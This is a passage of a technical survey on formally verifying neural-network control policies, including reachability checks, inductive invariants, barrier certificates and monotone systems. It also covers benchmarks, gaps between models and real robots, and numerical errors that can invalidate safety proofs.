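### Checking a navigation policy state by state

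Formal and statistical checks can also be combined. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use reachability tools to collect evidence about individual runs, then weight it by how often each task occurs to produce one reliability figure.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang et al., May 2026) applies a related idea to a wheeled robot that navigates between obstacles with a laser scanner. For each state on a recorded run, a verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the network's action when every input may be off by up to 0.01. The program then simulates nine actions from this range over one control interval, and the state passes if none of them causes a collision. The safety rate is the share of states that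 pass. He and colleagues say that only the bounds on the actions are formal, and that the collision check doesn't prove the closed loop safe.

He and colleagues train their policy, VIA, to avoid the worst outcomes rather than bad outcomes on average. It had a safety rate of 99.1% in simulation and collided in 1.7% of runs. Another method, RCPO, spent less time close to obstacles on average, but had a safety rate of 97.4% and collided in 4% of runs. They conclude that average cost misses risks that the reachability check detects.

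The check also misses risks. A policy trained with no safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4%, higher than RCPO's, yet it collided in 15% of runs. On a physical robot, VIA's safety rate stayed at 99.2% over 500 trials while its collision rate rose to 8%. In the runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states passed the check. The check covers only the next control interval, so a state can pass when the robot is already heading into a position it cannot escape.

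Formal verification also limits the size of the policy network. He et al. used hidden layers of only 26 neurons to make verification possible, and it still took 2.5 seconds per state.

### The reply from defenders of invariants

Those who favour invariants object that these guarantees hold only for the tested distribution and horizon. Zhu and colleagues simulate 50 seconds in each test run. A day contains 1,728 such periods, so if each carried a 0.3% risk of failure, the system would fail on 99.4% of days. 1,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a controller that almost never lasts a day. The calculation also assumes that each period begins like a new test run, but it actually begins where the last one ended.

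The distribution can change as well. Suppose a robot safely completes 99.9% of its deliveries on open floors and 95% of those in crowded corridors. If a tenth of its deliveries are in corridors, its overall reliability is 99.4%. If the owner moves half the deliveries there, it drops to 97.5%, although neither the robot nor the policy has changed. The airship of Teuber and colleagues, which passed its tests only because the simulated gusts were random, is a more extreme case.

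The objection most specific to learned policies is that, as Marzari and colleagues write in their survey, a policy "actively shapes the state distribution it encounters". Retraining a policy to fix one mistake can send it into states that the old policy never visited, so the old test runs no longer represent its behaviour. An inductive invariant avoids this problem because it covers every state in the set, including those the policy rarely reaches.

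These objections are strong for a system that runs continuously or faces an adversary, but weaker for a drone that flies for 50 steps and lands, provided it can land safely from any state the proof allows at step 50.

A K-step proof extends to all time if every run is back in the initial set at step K. The states visited in those K steps then form an inductive invariant, as in the search by Bacci and colleagues. The condition might hold for lane following, where a car keeps returning to the centre of its lane. A verifier that has already computed bounds for 80 steps would only have to check that the last set lies inside the first.

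## Does the approach reach high-dimensional systems?

Most of the proofs described so far concern systems with two to eight state variables. A humanoid robot has dozens of joints, and a model of a power grid can have thousands of variables. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their symbolic approach offers "a more promising verification pathway" for high-dimensional control than two alternatives. Tools that divide the state space into cells often took hours on systems with four variables, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, could handle about five. The largest systems in their paper have 16 and 18 variables, which supports the comparison but doesn't show whether the approach would work with 50 variables or 1,000.

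### State variables, neurons and inputs

"High-dimensional" can refer to the number of state variables, the number of neurons in the policy, or the number of inputs the policy receives. The number of state variables usually matters most, because an invariant is a set in the state space.

A large network doesn't necessarily make a proof hard. Zhou and Tripakis checked networks with 2,048 hidden neurons in about five seconds, but the system they verified had only two state variables. Network size matters even less for a shield, because the shield's proof does not involve the network.

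A controller can have many more inputs than the system has state variables. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested their method on a model race car with more than 16,000 inputs. A few state variables, such as position, heading and speed, are enough to describe a car's motion on a flat track. But if the policy takes camera images as input, the plant model must also describe how each state produces its image, and a verifier has to bound that description. Letting every pixel vary freely would be simpler, but it would include images that no camera could take. A shield can use the state alone, provided that something other than the images measures it accurately.

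### Counting the terms of a polynomial

Zhu and colleagues describe invariants with polynomials. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has

(n + d)! / (n! × d!)

coefficients. At degree four, this gives 15 coefficients for two variables and 4,845 for 16. At degree eight, 16 variables need 735,471. Zhu and colleagues measured how the degree affects their tool on three systems. The table adds the number of coefficients to their results.

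| System | Variables | Degree | Coefficients | Verification time | Shield interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | no proof in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 2 | 15 | no proof in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 4 | 70 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
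| Self-driving | 4 | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 8 | 735,471 | no proof in 2 hours | – | – |

The failures at the two ends of the table probably have different causes. Searching for a polynomial with six coefficients takes little computation, so the pendulum most likely failed at degree two because no quadratic invariant had a suitable shape. For the platoon at degree eight, the search is too big. To show that a polynomial of this size is a sum of squares, the solver needs a matrix with 4,845 rows and columns, which has 11.7 million unknown entries. At degree four the matrix has only 153 rows and columns.

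A higher-degree invariant is also less restrictive, so the shield intervenes less often. Interventions fell by 24% on the pendulum but only 4% on the self-driving task, where evaluating the longer polynomial nearly quadrupled the added running time.

At a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows much more slowly with the number of variables than the number of grid cells does. For 16 variables, a grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10³² cells, while a degree-four polynomial has 4,845 coefficients. This slower growth is the best argument for the 2019 claim. But a system with 100 variables would need 4.6 million coefficients at degree four and 5,151 at degree two. The method could plausibly reach 100 variables only where a quadratic invariant is enough, and a quadratic invariant was apparently not enough even for the two-variable pendulum.

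In recent measurements, running time grew faster than the number of terms. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran PRoTECT, a tool that finds polynomial barrier certificates with sums of squares, on linear systems with four, six and eight variables. It took 0.8, 7.7 and 67.8 seconds, so adding two variables multiplied the time by about nine.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in 2026

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the best result that any controller could achieve. It starts from a function ℓ that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The value V of a state is the lowest ℓ along a run from that state, under the best possible control. If V is positive, some controller can keep the system safe.

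For the braking car, ℓ can be the distance d to the obstacle, and V is the distance left after full braking:

V = d − v²/16

This is positive when v² is below 16d, which gives the car's inductive invariant again, without its boundary. The method doesn't depend on choosing a good template, and it finds the largest possible set. But V rarely has a formula, so classical solvers compute it on a grid. With 100 points for each of five variables, the grid has ten billion points.

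Grid solvers still have this limit. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes them as accurate but restricted to relatively low-dimensional systems. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls this a significant limitation for robot arms, humanoids and groups of robots.

Researchers have reached more variables by training a network to approximate V. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, tested such methods on a quadrotor with 13 variables and an artificial system with 40. Their own method divides time into slices and trains one network per slice, working backwards from the end. They prove that an exact version of this scheme converges to V as the steps shrink. They also cite a bound on how far errors in training can push the resulting controller below the best value in one slice:

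(ε + 2βδ) / (1 − β)²

Here δ is the largest error in the learned values, ε is the largest loss from choosing imperfect actions, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the step sizes. If β is 0.9 and δ and ε are both 0.001, the bound is 0.28, so small errors can become large ones. A more basic difficulty is that training measures errors only at sampled states, while δ is the largest error over all states. Lee and colleagues therefore report how often their networks classify unsafe states as safe.

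*ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods recover V exactly only when the training error vanishes over the whole domain. It trains the network towards a function that overestimates the danger. This should make the network less likely to classify an unsafe state as safe, but it can still do so where it fails to match that function. Neural Hamilton-Jacobi methods have thus gone from about five variables to 40 by giving up the proof. The system sizes they handle should therefore be compared with those of statistical methods, such as the conformal bounds of Ma and colleagues for a system with 72 variables.

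### The largest systems with proofs

The table compares some of the largest systems for which researchers have proved safety for unlimited time. It includes the small system of Zhou and Tripakis because its neural network is large.

| Source and system | State variables | Hidden neurons in the policy | Time | What the proof relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Tripakis: moving object | 2 | 2,048 | at most 5.2 s | a rectangle chosen by hand |
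| Bacci and colleagues: cruise control | 6 | 64 or 128 | 171 s on average | a template designed by experts |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues: nonlinear test system | 9 | no policy | 1.1 s | suitable training settings |
| Zhu and colleagues: 8-car platoon | 16 | 1,200 | 1,217 s | a shield that is always on |
| Zhu and colleagues: filtered oscillator | 18 | 440 | 618 s | a shield that is always on |
| Alavi and colleagues: road traffic | 1,000 | no policy | 542 s | monotonicity |
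| Alavi and colleagues: coupled oscillators | 13,659 | 1,200 | 787 s | monotonicity, policy trained with the proof |

For networks that run without a shield, the limit on the number of variables is lower than it might appear from the table. Shi and colleagues verified a jointly trained controller for a system with eight variables. For a 12-variable quadrotor, Li, Zhong and colleagues still found violations after training, and Wu and colleagues proved safety for only 15 steps. Song and colleagues worked with already trained controllers and went no higher than six variables.

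The shielded systems with 16 and 18 variables are therefore still large for this field seven years later. In the table, only the two systems of Alavi and colleagues are much larger, with about 56 and 760 times as many variables as the filtered oscillator.

### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In road traffic, for example, if a road has more cars on it now, or more cars enter, no segment will have fewer cars a moment later.

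Alavi and colleagues also assume that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every state in which each variable is at least as high. This holds for hazards such as too many cars on a road or too much of a drug in the blood. It fails for a pendulum that can fall to either side, because raising the angle from −90 degrees to 0 makes the state safe.

Their main theorem is that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, one whose value never falls when a state variable rises. If the system is safe, a certificate can be built from the reachable set together with every state that lies below a reachable state in all variables. This enlarged set contains no unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe. It is also inductive, because a state below a reachable state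 moves to one below that reachable state's successor, which is reachable too. A function that is low on this set and high elsewhere is therefore a monotone certificate.

Monotonicity makes such a certificate easy to check. Divide the state space into boxes, and call the corner of a box with the lowest values its bottom and the one with the highest values its top. Let B be the certificate, F the closed loop and δ the threshold. It is enough to check that:

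- B is at most δ at the top of every box that covers initial states;
- B is above δ at the bottom of every box that covers unsafe states;
- for every box, if B is at most δ at the bottom, then B(F(top)) is at most δ.

The last check covers every state s in the box. If B(s) is at most δ, then B is also at most δ at the bottom corner, and the successor of s lies below the successor of the top corner. With disturbances, the check uses their lowest values at the bottom corner and their highest values at the top corner. A box with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but the check uses only these two.

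The number of boxes can still be a problem. On a road with two segments, this one-step check needed 103,000 boxes, which Alavi and colleagues reduced to four by using k-induction with k = 100. The network that represents B is monotone by construction, so training only has to satisfy the conditions at the corners. The program needs only a simulator, not the plant's equations, but someone must already know that the plant is monotone.

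The approach scaled well on a model of interacting populations. Going from two variables to 100 raised the time from 5.2 to 10.1 seconds and the number of simulator samples from 9 to 107. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, solved the two-variable version but not the three-variable one within 12 hours. But Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that FOSSIL solved a nine-variable system in 1.6 seconds, so the number of variables a tool can handle depends on the system.

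### Is there a neural policy in the loop?

Only the oscillator networks of Alavi and colleagues contain a neural policy. The traffic, population and ribosome models have no controller, and in the traffic model the cars entering the road act as a disturbance. Alavi and colleagues trained the oscillator policy together with its certificate, without reinforcement learning. They also required the policy to be monotone, so its actions never fall when a state variable rises, whereas ordinary feedback pushes a variable down when it gets too high.

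The oscillators are also easy to keep safe. Each one has a phase that starts between 0 and π/16, and its neighbours pull it towards their own phases. A state is unsafe if any phase exceeds π/8. If the controller always outputs zero, the state doesn't change when all phases are 0 or all are π/16, because no oscillator pulls on another. These two states are opposite corners of the initial box, so by monotonicity every state in the box stays in it. The box is therefore already an inductive invariant, whether the network has two oscillators or 13,659.

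The traffic proof can be just as short. The density on each of the 1,000 road segments starts at 5 or less and must not exceed 40. If every density is 15 and cars enter at the maximum rate of 7.5, each segment passes cars on at a rate of 9.75, so the density of the first segment falls to 13.9 and the others stay at 15. Because the system is monotone, a road with all densities at or below 15 stays that way. This proof needs one simulator query, while the algorithm of Alavi and colleagues used 151,001 samples. Their algorithm finds certificates without anyone guessing the right box, but these examples do not show that it can solve hard problems with thousands of variables.

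The usual control problems are not monotone either. To balance a pendulum, a controller has to reduce the angular velocity when the angle is too high, which monotonicity forbids. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the assumption entails "limited loss of generality". One such embedding tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable. For the rotating system described earlier, these bounds form the ever-growing boxes, so the larger system becomes unsafe even though the original is safe. None of their experiments involves embedding a non-monotone system.

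### What shared benchmarks provide

Results on systems that each group chose itself cannot settle how far these methods scale. The closest thing to a common test is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition whose neural-network category covers complete closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools ran on the same hardware. The controllers are fixed, so no tool can retrain them to make a proof easier.

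The competition is useful for measuring progress on a fixed set of problems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), for instance, found that some tools had become up to ten times faster within a year. The competition is less useful for assessing how well tools handle high-dimensional systems. The 2026 round has the same 12 benchmarks as the previous one, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The cruise-control benchmark has six state variables and a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Two others, a cart with a rotating weight and a simple model of a car, have four state variables each.

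These benchmarks also require safety only for a limited time. The tools have to show that no collision happens within five seconds in the cruise-control task, and that the cart stays within its limits for 20 seconds. A tool can therefore solve them by following runs forward, without finding an invariant. Several of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller rather than by reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues add that compromises in choosing the benchmarks may favour some tools.

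A better test would use systems that can be scaled up without changing the task, and would require safety for unlimited time. The policies should come from people who do not build verifiers and who train with ordinary reinforcement learning. The tasks should require feedback, so that a controller that does nothing fails, and the results should include the size of the region proven safe as well as the verification time.

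A platoon of cars would be a natural test of scaling, since each extra car adds two variables. Zhu and colleagues needed 609 seconds for four cars and 1,217 seconds for eight, but these two results do not establish a trend because the four-car case required four linear programs and the eight-car case required only one. Tests with 16, 32 and 64 cars would show where each method stops working.

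## Does a proof about the model hold for the machine?

A safety proof is about equations that only approximate the machine. If the machine can do something the equations exclude, even a correct proof does not cover that behavior. The gaps arise in how the equations model timing, dynamics, disturbances and sensors, and in the definition of "unsafe".

### Between two samples

Most of the proofs described so far cover the state only at the instants when the controller acts. Suppose a cart is at position 0 and moving at 1 m/s, and the controller holds its acceleration at −20 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. After t seconds its position in metres is

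t − 10t²

The cart's position is 0 m at the start and end of the step, but 0.025 m halfway through. At the end of the step, the cart is moving at −1 m/s. If the controller next applies +20 m/s², the cart swings to −0.025 m and returns to its original state. The two sampled states, both at position 0, therefore form an inductive invariant of the sampled system. If positions above 0.02 m are unsafe, the proof is correct for the samples, but the real cart exceeds the limit five times a second.

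Song and colleagues' remedy is to bound the actions that the controller can choose inside the invariant, and use this to bound how far the state can move between samples. They then enlarge the invariant by that distance and check that the larger set contains no unsafe state. The cart's position is never more than aT²/8 from the straight line between two samples, where a is the size of the acceleration and T is the length of the step. This gives the 0.025 m that the proof left out. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it would be 0.25 mm.

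Because the margin shrinks so quickly, Song and colleagues suggest "empirically" leaving it out when the steps are short enough. But without a number for "short enough", the result is no longer a proof about the continuous motion. Teuber and colleagues and Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by treating time as continuous in their theorem-prover proofs.

Delay is another timing problem. In the two-variable system, x′ = y and y′ = x + u, with u = −1.5x. Suppose that each action takes effect one step late, and that the system starts at x = y = 0.5 with no action waiting. Then x takes the values

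0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.25, −0.25, −1, 0.125, −0.625, 1.625

and becomes unsafe at the eighth step. Without the delay, |x| never exceeds 0.5. The remedy is to add the waiting action to the state as a third variable. No inductive invariant then exists for these initial states, so the problem shows up before deployment.

### Approximate equations

Zhu and colleagues replace the differential equation with Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. If the cart accelerates from 1 m/s at +20 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.2 m, but an Euler step gives 0.1 m. With the 0.01-second steps they use in their simulations, the error would be 1 mm per step. They acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants, and mention Runge-Kutta methods as a more precise alternative. These methods reduce the error but do not bound it, and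 they raise the degree of the polynomials in the proof.

Zhu and colleagues also replace non-polynomial terms by Taylor expansions. For example, the first two terms of the sine are

sin η ≈ η − η³/6

At 20 degrees the error is about 0.01%. At 90 degrees the approximation is 7.5% too small, so a model that used it would underestimate how fast a pendulum falls.

An engineer can bound both errors over the invariant and treat them as a disturbance. The invariant then needs a margin. The square where |x| and |y| are at most 1 has no margin in the x direction, because y = 1 leads to x = 1, and any positive error then makes the next state unsafe. If we lower the limit on |y| to 0.75, one step gives |x′| at most 0.75 and |y′| at most 0.5. Each value can then be off by up to 0.25 and the next state will still be in the rectangle, which also contains all the initial states. A set that stays inductive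 under every permitted error is called a robust invariant.

### Disturbances without a limit

A margin works only if the disturbance has a limit. Zhu and colleagues treat road curvature as the disturbance in their lane-keeping task, and a survey of the road can find its maximum. For disturbances in general, they assume one can estimate tight bounds at runtime by fitting a multivariate normal distribution. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so disturbances that follow one will sometimes exceed any finite bound.

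Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed and independent from step to step, and the proof allows for disturbances of up to five standard deviations. The disturbance exceeds this bound in about 6 of every 10 million steps. At 100 steps per second, a day has 8.64 million steps, so the disturbance exceeds the bound at least once on 99% of days. With a bound of six standard deviations, this happens on about 1.7% of days.

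The system may stay safe after such a failure if the state is far from the edge of the invariant, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The guarantee is now probabilistic and depends on the far tail of the fitted distribution, where there are hardly any measurements. If the estimate grows while the system is running, the invariant must be proved again with the new bound.

### When the plant changes

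Zhu and colleagues also changed the plant after training. They used larger networks, with layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, and built a new shield for each changed plant without retraining the network. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each.

| Change | Failed runs without a shield | Time to build the new shield | Shield interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
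| CartPole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 2.91% |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 8.11% |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 6.53% |
| Self-driving: added obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 8.42% |

The new shields prevented the failures, and each required solving only one linear program. Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so replacing the shield was much faster than replacing the network.

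But in each case, Zhu and colleagues gave the tool the new equations. In practice, someone has to notice that the pendulum is 0.3 kg heavier and work out the new model before the 581 seconds begin. Until then, the old shield relies on the wrong equations. The results do not include the old shields, so they do not show how large a change a shield can tolerate.

A runtime check can detect some changes by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. In the example with the rectangle, an error above 0.25 means the margin no longer covers the plant, and the system should switch to an emergency procedure. The check detects an error only after a step has gone wrong, and it may miss a change until the change matters. For example, the mass of a frictionless pendulum affects only how strongly it responds to the controller. Near the upright position the controller pushes only gently, so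 a heavier pendulum behaves almost exactly as predicted. The error becomes large when the pendulum leans and the controller has to push hard, which leaves little time to react.

### The racing car and its sensors

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested verified neural controllers on a real one-tenth-scale car that drives through corridors with right-angle turns. The car runs at constant throttle, reaches about 2.4 m/s, and measures its distance from the walls with LiDAR. A full scan has 1,081 laser rays, but the verifier, Verisig, could handle only about 40.

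They used reinforcement learning to train twelve networks that steer using 21 rays. They then tried to prove that a car starting in a strip 20 cm wide stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one turn. Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve networks. The proofs cover 70 control steps and do not use an invariant.

Each network then drove the real car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, and ten times with them uncovered.

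| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 6 of 70 runs | 23 of 70 runs |
| Five not verified | 5 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

The crashes came from faulty LiDAR readings. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor registers no obstacle in that direction. The proof covered only a model in which every ray measures the true distance to the wall, so it did not apply to these readings. Removing five rays near the corner in simulation produced similar crashes, and one verified network was safe in 24% of those runs. On the real car, the same network crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered.

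When the surfaces were covered, the unverified networks crashed about as rarely as the verified ones, so the results do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in that setting. The training algorithm made a much bigger difference than verification did. With the surfaces uncovered, the six networks trained with DDPG crashed in 38 of 60 runs, while the six trained with TD3, a more stable successor, crashed in 6 of 60.

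A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), adds the faults to the model. A network trained on 115 recorded runs predicts which rays will fail at each position of the car. A second network, the denoiser, corrects the scan before the controller receives it. Verisig then proved that one of the earlier controllers can take the turn safely despite the predicted faults.

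The proof now depends on the fault model, which is too optimistic. In simulations using this model without the denoiser, four controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs. On the real car, they were safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0%. Each real figure comes from only ten runs, so the first three differences could easily be chance, but a controller that is safe 29% of the time has only a 3% chance of crashing in all ten. On some scans, steering under the predicted faults differed from steering under the real ones by as much as 30 degrees, the full range. Waite and colleagues used all the recorded runs for training, so they had no separate test data. They left an experiment on a real platform for future work.

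### Newer hardware tests

Experiments also show that verified policies can behave badly on hardware. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) ran only verified policies on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. One cart-pole policy, which adds a learned correction to a conventional model-based controller, oscillated persistently at 50 decisions per second and more strongly at 100. The policy from standard deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable at 100. The paper suggests that policies with a learned correction are more sensitive to errors in the model, because they still depend on the model-based controller.

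Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, report better results on the same kinds of machine. They train a policy under simulated disturbances and keep enlarging its set of starting states as long as it passes a statistical test. For the quadrotor, the final region had 224 times the volume of one certified mathematically. On hardware, policies from the last stage of training worked better than those from the first, so Curcio and colleagues propose the size of the verified region as a measure of readiness. This fits the case for robust invariants, since a policy that tolerates more in simulation has more room for errors in the model. The guarantee is statistical and covers a limited time.

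*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) separates a robot's safety module from the rest of its policy. On a Stretch 2 robot, the method certified the module for 77.1% of its possible inputs, and a shield covered the rest. The robot completed fewer tasks than in simulation, but the paper reports that the safety guarantee carried over, provided the safety sensors are properly calibrated. The proof therefore assumes much less about the robot's inputs, because errors in those the safety module doesn't use, such as the robot's estimated location, cannot invalidate it. Separating the modules would not have helped the racing car, which crashed because its safety sensor failed.

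The navigation policy of He and colleagues collided more often on a real robot than in simulation. They attribute its lower success rate to sensor noise and actuation delays. They also trained it on a simulated TurtleBot3 but tested it on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal.

### The wrong unsafe set

Even with a perfect model, a proof does not guarantee safety if the unsafe set is wrong. For a Segway-like vehicle, Zhu and colleagues lowered the pendulum's limits on angle and angular velocity from 90 to 30. The old proof is still correct, but its invariant now contains unsafe states. Without a shield, the network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 runs. A shield built for the new limits prevented all 41 violations and changed 414 of five million decisions.

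A formula can also differ from what its author meant. Manganaris and colleagues write that behaving "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity", and recommend temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time. In their example, a robot must never be in a conference room while the room is occupied. They write this rule as

□ busy ⇒ ¬ inside

where □ means "always", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". By the usual convention, □ applies only to "busy". The formula then means that if the room is occupied forever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot could satisfy this and still walk in on a meeting. The rule needs brackets:

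□ (busy ⇒ ¬ inside)

A verifier given the first version could correctly prove that a policy satisfies it, even though the policy breaks the intended rule.

No verifier can detect this kind of mistake without a second description of what people want. Engineers can test a specification on recorded runs, including accidents and near misses, and check that it rejects the bad ones. Signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for real-valued measurements, also gives each run a score for how far it is from breaking the rule. If the limit is 30 degrees and the largest angle is 25, the score is 5. A near miss with a high score suggests that the specification omits something.

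### Certificates built from data

If the equations are doubtful, one could try to build the certificate from measurements. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x, x² or sin²x, with unknown weights. For example, suppose that

x′ = ax + bx²

and that three successive readings are 1, 0.6 and 0.336. Then a + b = 0.6 and 0.6a + 0.36b = 0.336, so a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. This recovers the dynamics exactly, and a solver can check a barrier certificate against them.

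In their main example, Wooding and colleagues recover a system with two variables and six possible terms from a run of seven readings. They train a small neural barrier that can rise by up to 0.1 in one step but must be no higher after two steps than before. The solver rejects the first candidate and accepts the second. The accepted function fails the ordinary one-step condition, so the weaker condition was necessary for this certificate.

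Instead of assuming that the equations are known, the method assumes that the list of terms includes every term in the true dynamics and that the run is varied enough to determine all the weights. It also assumes noise-free readings, which no real sensor provides. If the last reading in the small example were 0.34 instead of 0.336, the method would give a ≈ 0.517 and b ≈ 0.083. The interval from 0 to 5.5 is inductive in this slightly wrong model, but in the real system x goes from 5.5 to 5.775 and then grows without limit.

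Wooding and colleagues point to existing methods that handle noisy data or missing terms, but the methods for missing terms require a known bound on what is missing. Their own experiments are all simulations in discrete time.

The theorem also assumes that the system never leaves the state space on which the solver checks the conditions. In the paper's main example, both variables must lie between −2 and 2, but a run from the initial state (1.5, −1) takes the first variable above 2 after 11 steps. From then on, the certificate does not constrain the run. The proof is therefore incomplete, although the system may well be safe, since this run keeps moving away from the unsafe region.

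### An experiment that would settle it

For a particular machine, the most informative experiment would test the assumptions of the proof directly, and not only count crashes:

1. Before the test, write down the invariant, the largest permitted one-step error, the longest delay, the largest sensor error and the range of operating conditions.
2. Start runs throughout the invariant, with many near its edge, and include the worst permitted conditions, such as the heaviest load and the shiniest walls.
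3. Measure the true state with separate instruments, such as motion-capture cameras, several times per control step. Compare it with the model's predictions and with the controller's own sensors.
4. Repeat the runs with unverified controllers trained in the same way, to see whether verification predicts safety on hardware.
5. Change the machine beyond the permitted range and see whether the runtime check raises the alarm early enough for the system to recover.

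If an error exceeds its limit, the proof does not apply to this machine, even if nothing crashed. If a run leaves the invariant while every assumption holds, the proof is wrong. If neither happens, the test supports the proof for the conditions it covered, subject to the usual statistical limits.

Inductive proofs suit such a test because their assumptions are about single steps. A ten-minute run at 100 steps per second gives 60,000 comparisons between model and machine, although they are not independent, while checking only whether the machine crashes gives one result in the same time. For the racing car, comparing the LiDAR readings with the known distances to the walls could have revealed the missing rays before the car hit anything.

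## Can the proof itself be trusted?

A proof can be wrong even when tests on the machine support its assumptions. Numerical solvers often satisfy conditions only approximately, most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and all of this software can have bugs. Any of these problems can make a tool return "safe" for an unsafe system.

### Conditions that almost hold

Sum-of-squares solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop when the conditions hold to within a small tolerance. For example, the polynomial x² − 2xy + y² equals (x − y)², so it is never negative. But if the solver returns −2.000002 instead of −2 as the coefficient of xy, the polynomial equals −0.000002 at x = y = 1. If the polynomial was supposed to be the decrease in a barrier certificate E, then E increases at that point.

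Such small errors matter because the proof covers unlimited time. In the two-variable system, V = x² + 2y² is at most 0.75 on the initial states and exceeds 1 on the unsafe ones. If a verifier accepts increases in V of up to a millionth per step, V could rise from 0.75 to 1 in 250,000 steps, or about 42 minutes at 100 steps per second.

A tolerance is harmless if the condition has enough margin. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues needs a tolerance because V cannot fall at the goal itself. The condition in their code is

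V(s′) − V(s) + 0.1V(s) < 10⁻⁶

so V must fall wherever it is at least 10⁻⁵. A region of the form "V is at most c" is then still forward-invariant for any c above 10⁻⁵, provided that it fits inside the box the verifier checked. Without the term 0.1V(s), V could drift upwards as described above.

For polynomials, a program can repeat the check in exact arithmetic:

1. Round the coefficients of E and of the controller to fractions.
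2. Compute E(s) − E(s′) exactly.
3. Write the result as zᵀQz, adjusting the solver's matrix Q so that the two sides are exactly equal.
4. Confirm that Q has no negative eigenvalues. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), it is enough that a and c − b²/a are both positive.

In the two-variable system, the drop in E is 0.5x² + y², so these two numbers are 0.5 and 1. Tiny rounding errors cannot make them negative. For the faulty polynomial above, the second number is about −0.000002, so the program rejects it. Devadze, Magron and Streif (2025) check exact certificates of this kind in a proof assistant.

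The shield must also use the same fractions as the proof. In the Duffing example, E₁ is only about −1 at one corner of the initial set. Changing the coefficient of x⁴ by 0.05 changes E₁ there by about 2, so rounding that coefficient to one decimal place could leave the corner outside the invariant.

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran five existing tools on 51 systems to measure how often certificates fail a strict check. At least one tool found a certificate for 19 systems by the tools' own standards, but only 11 systems had a certificate that met the exact conditions. One tool based on sums of squares lost four of its seven certificates. The other losses came from an SMT solver that accepts small violations.

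### Floating-point networks

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up many numbers, so its output depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They used the verifier MIPVerify to prove that small changes to an image could not alter a network's classification. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels.

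The test used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the search found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. A fast but less precise convolution method accounted for 32 of the 82. The search looked for the worst case, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for normal use.

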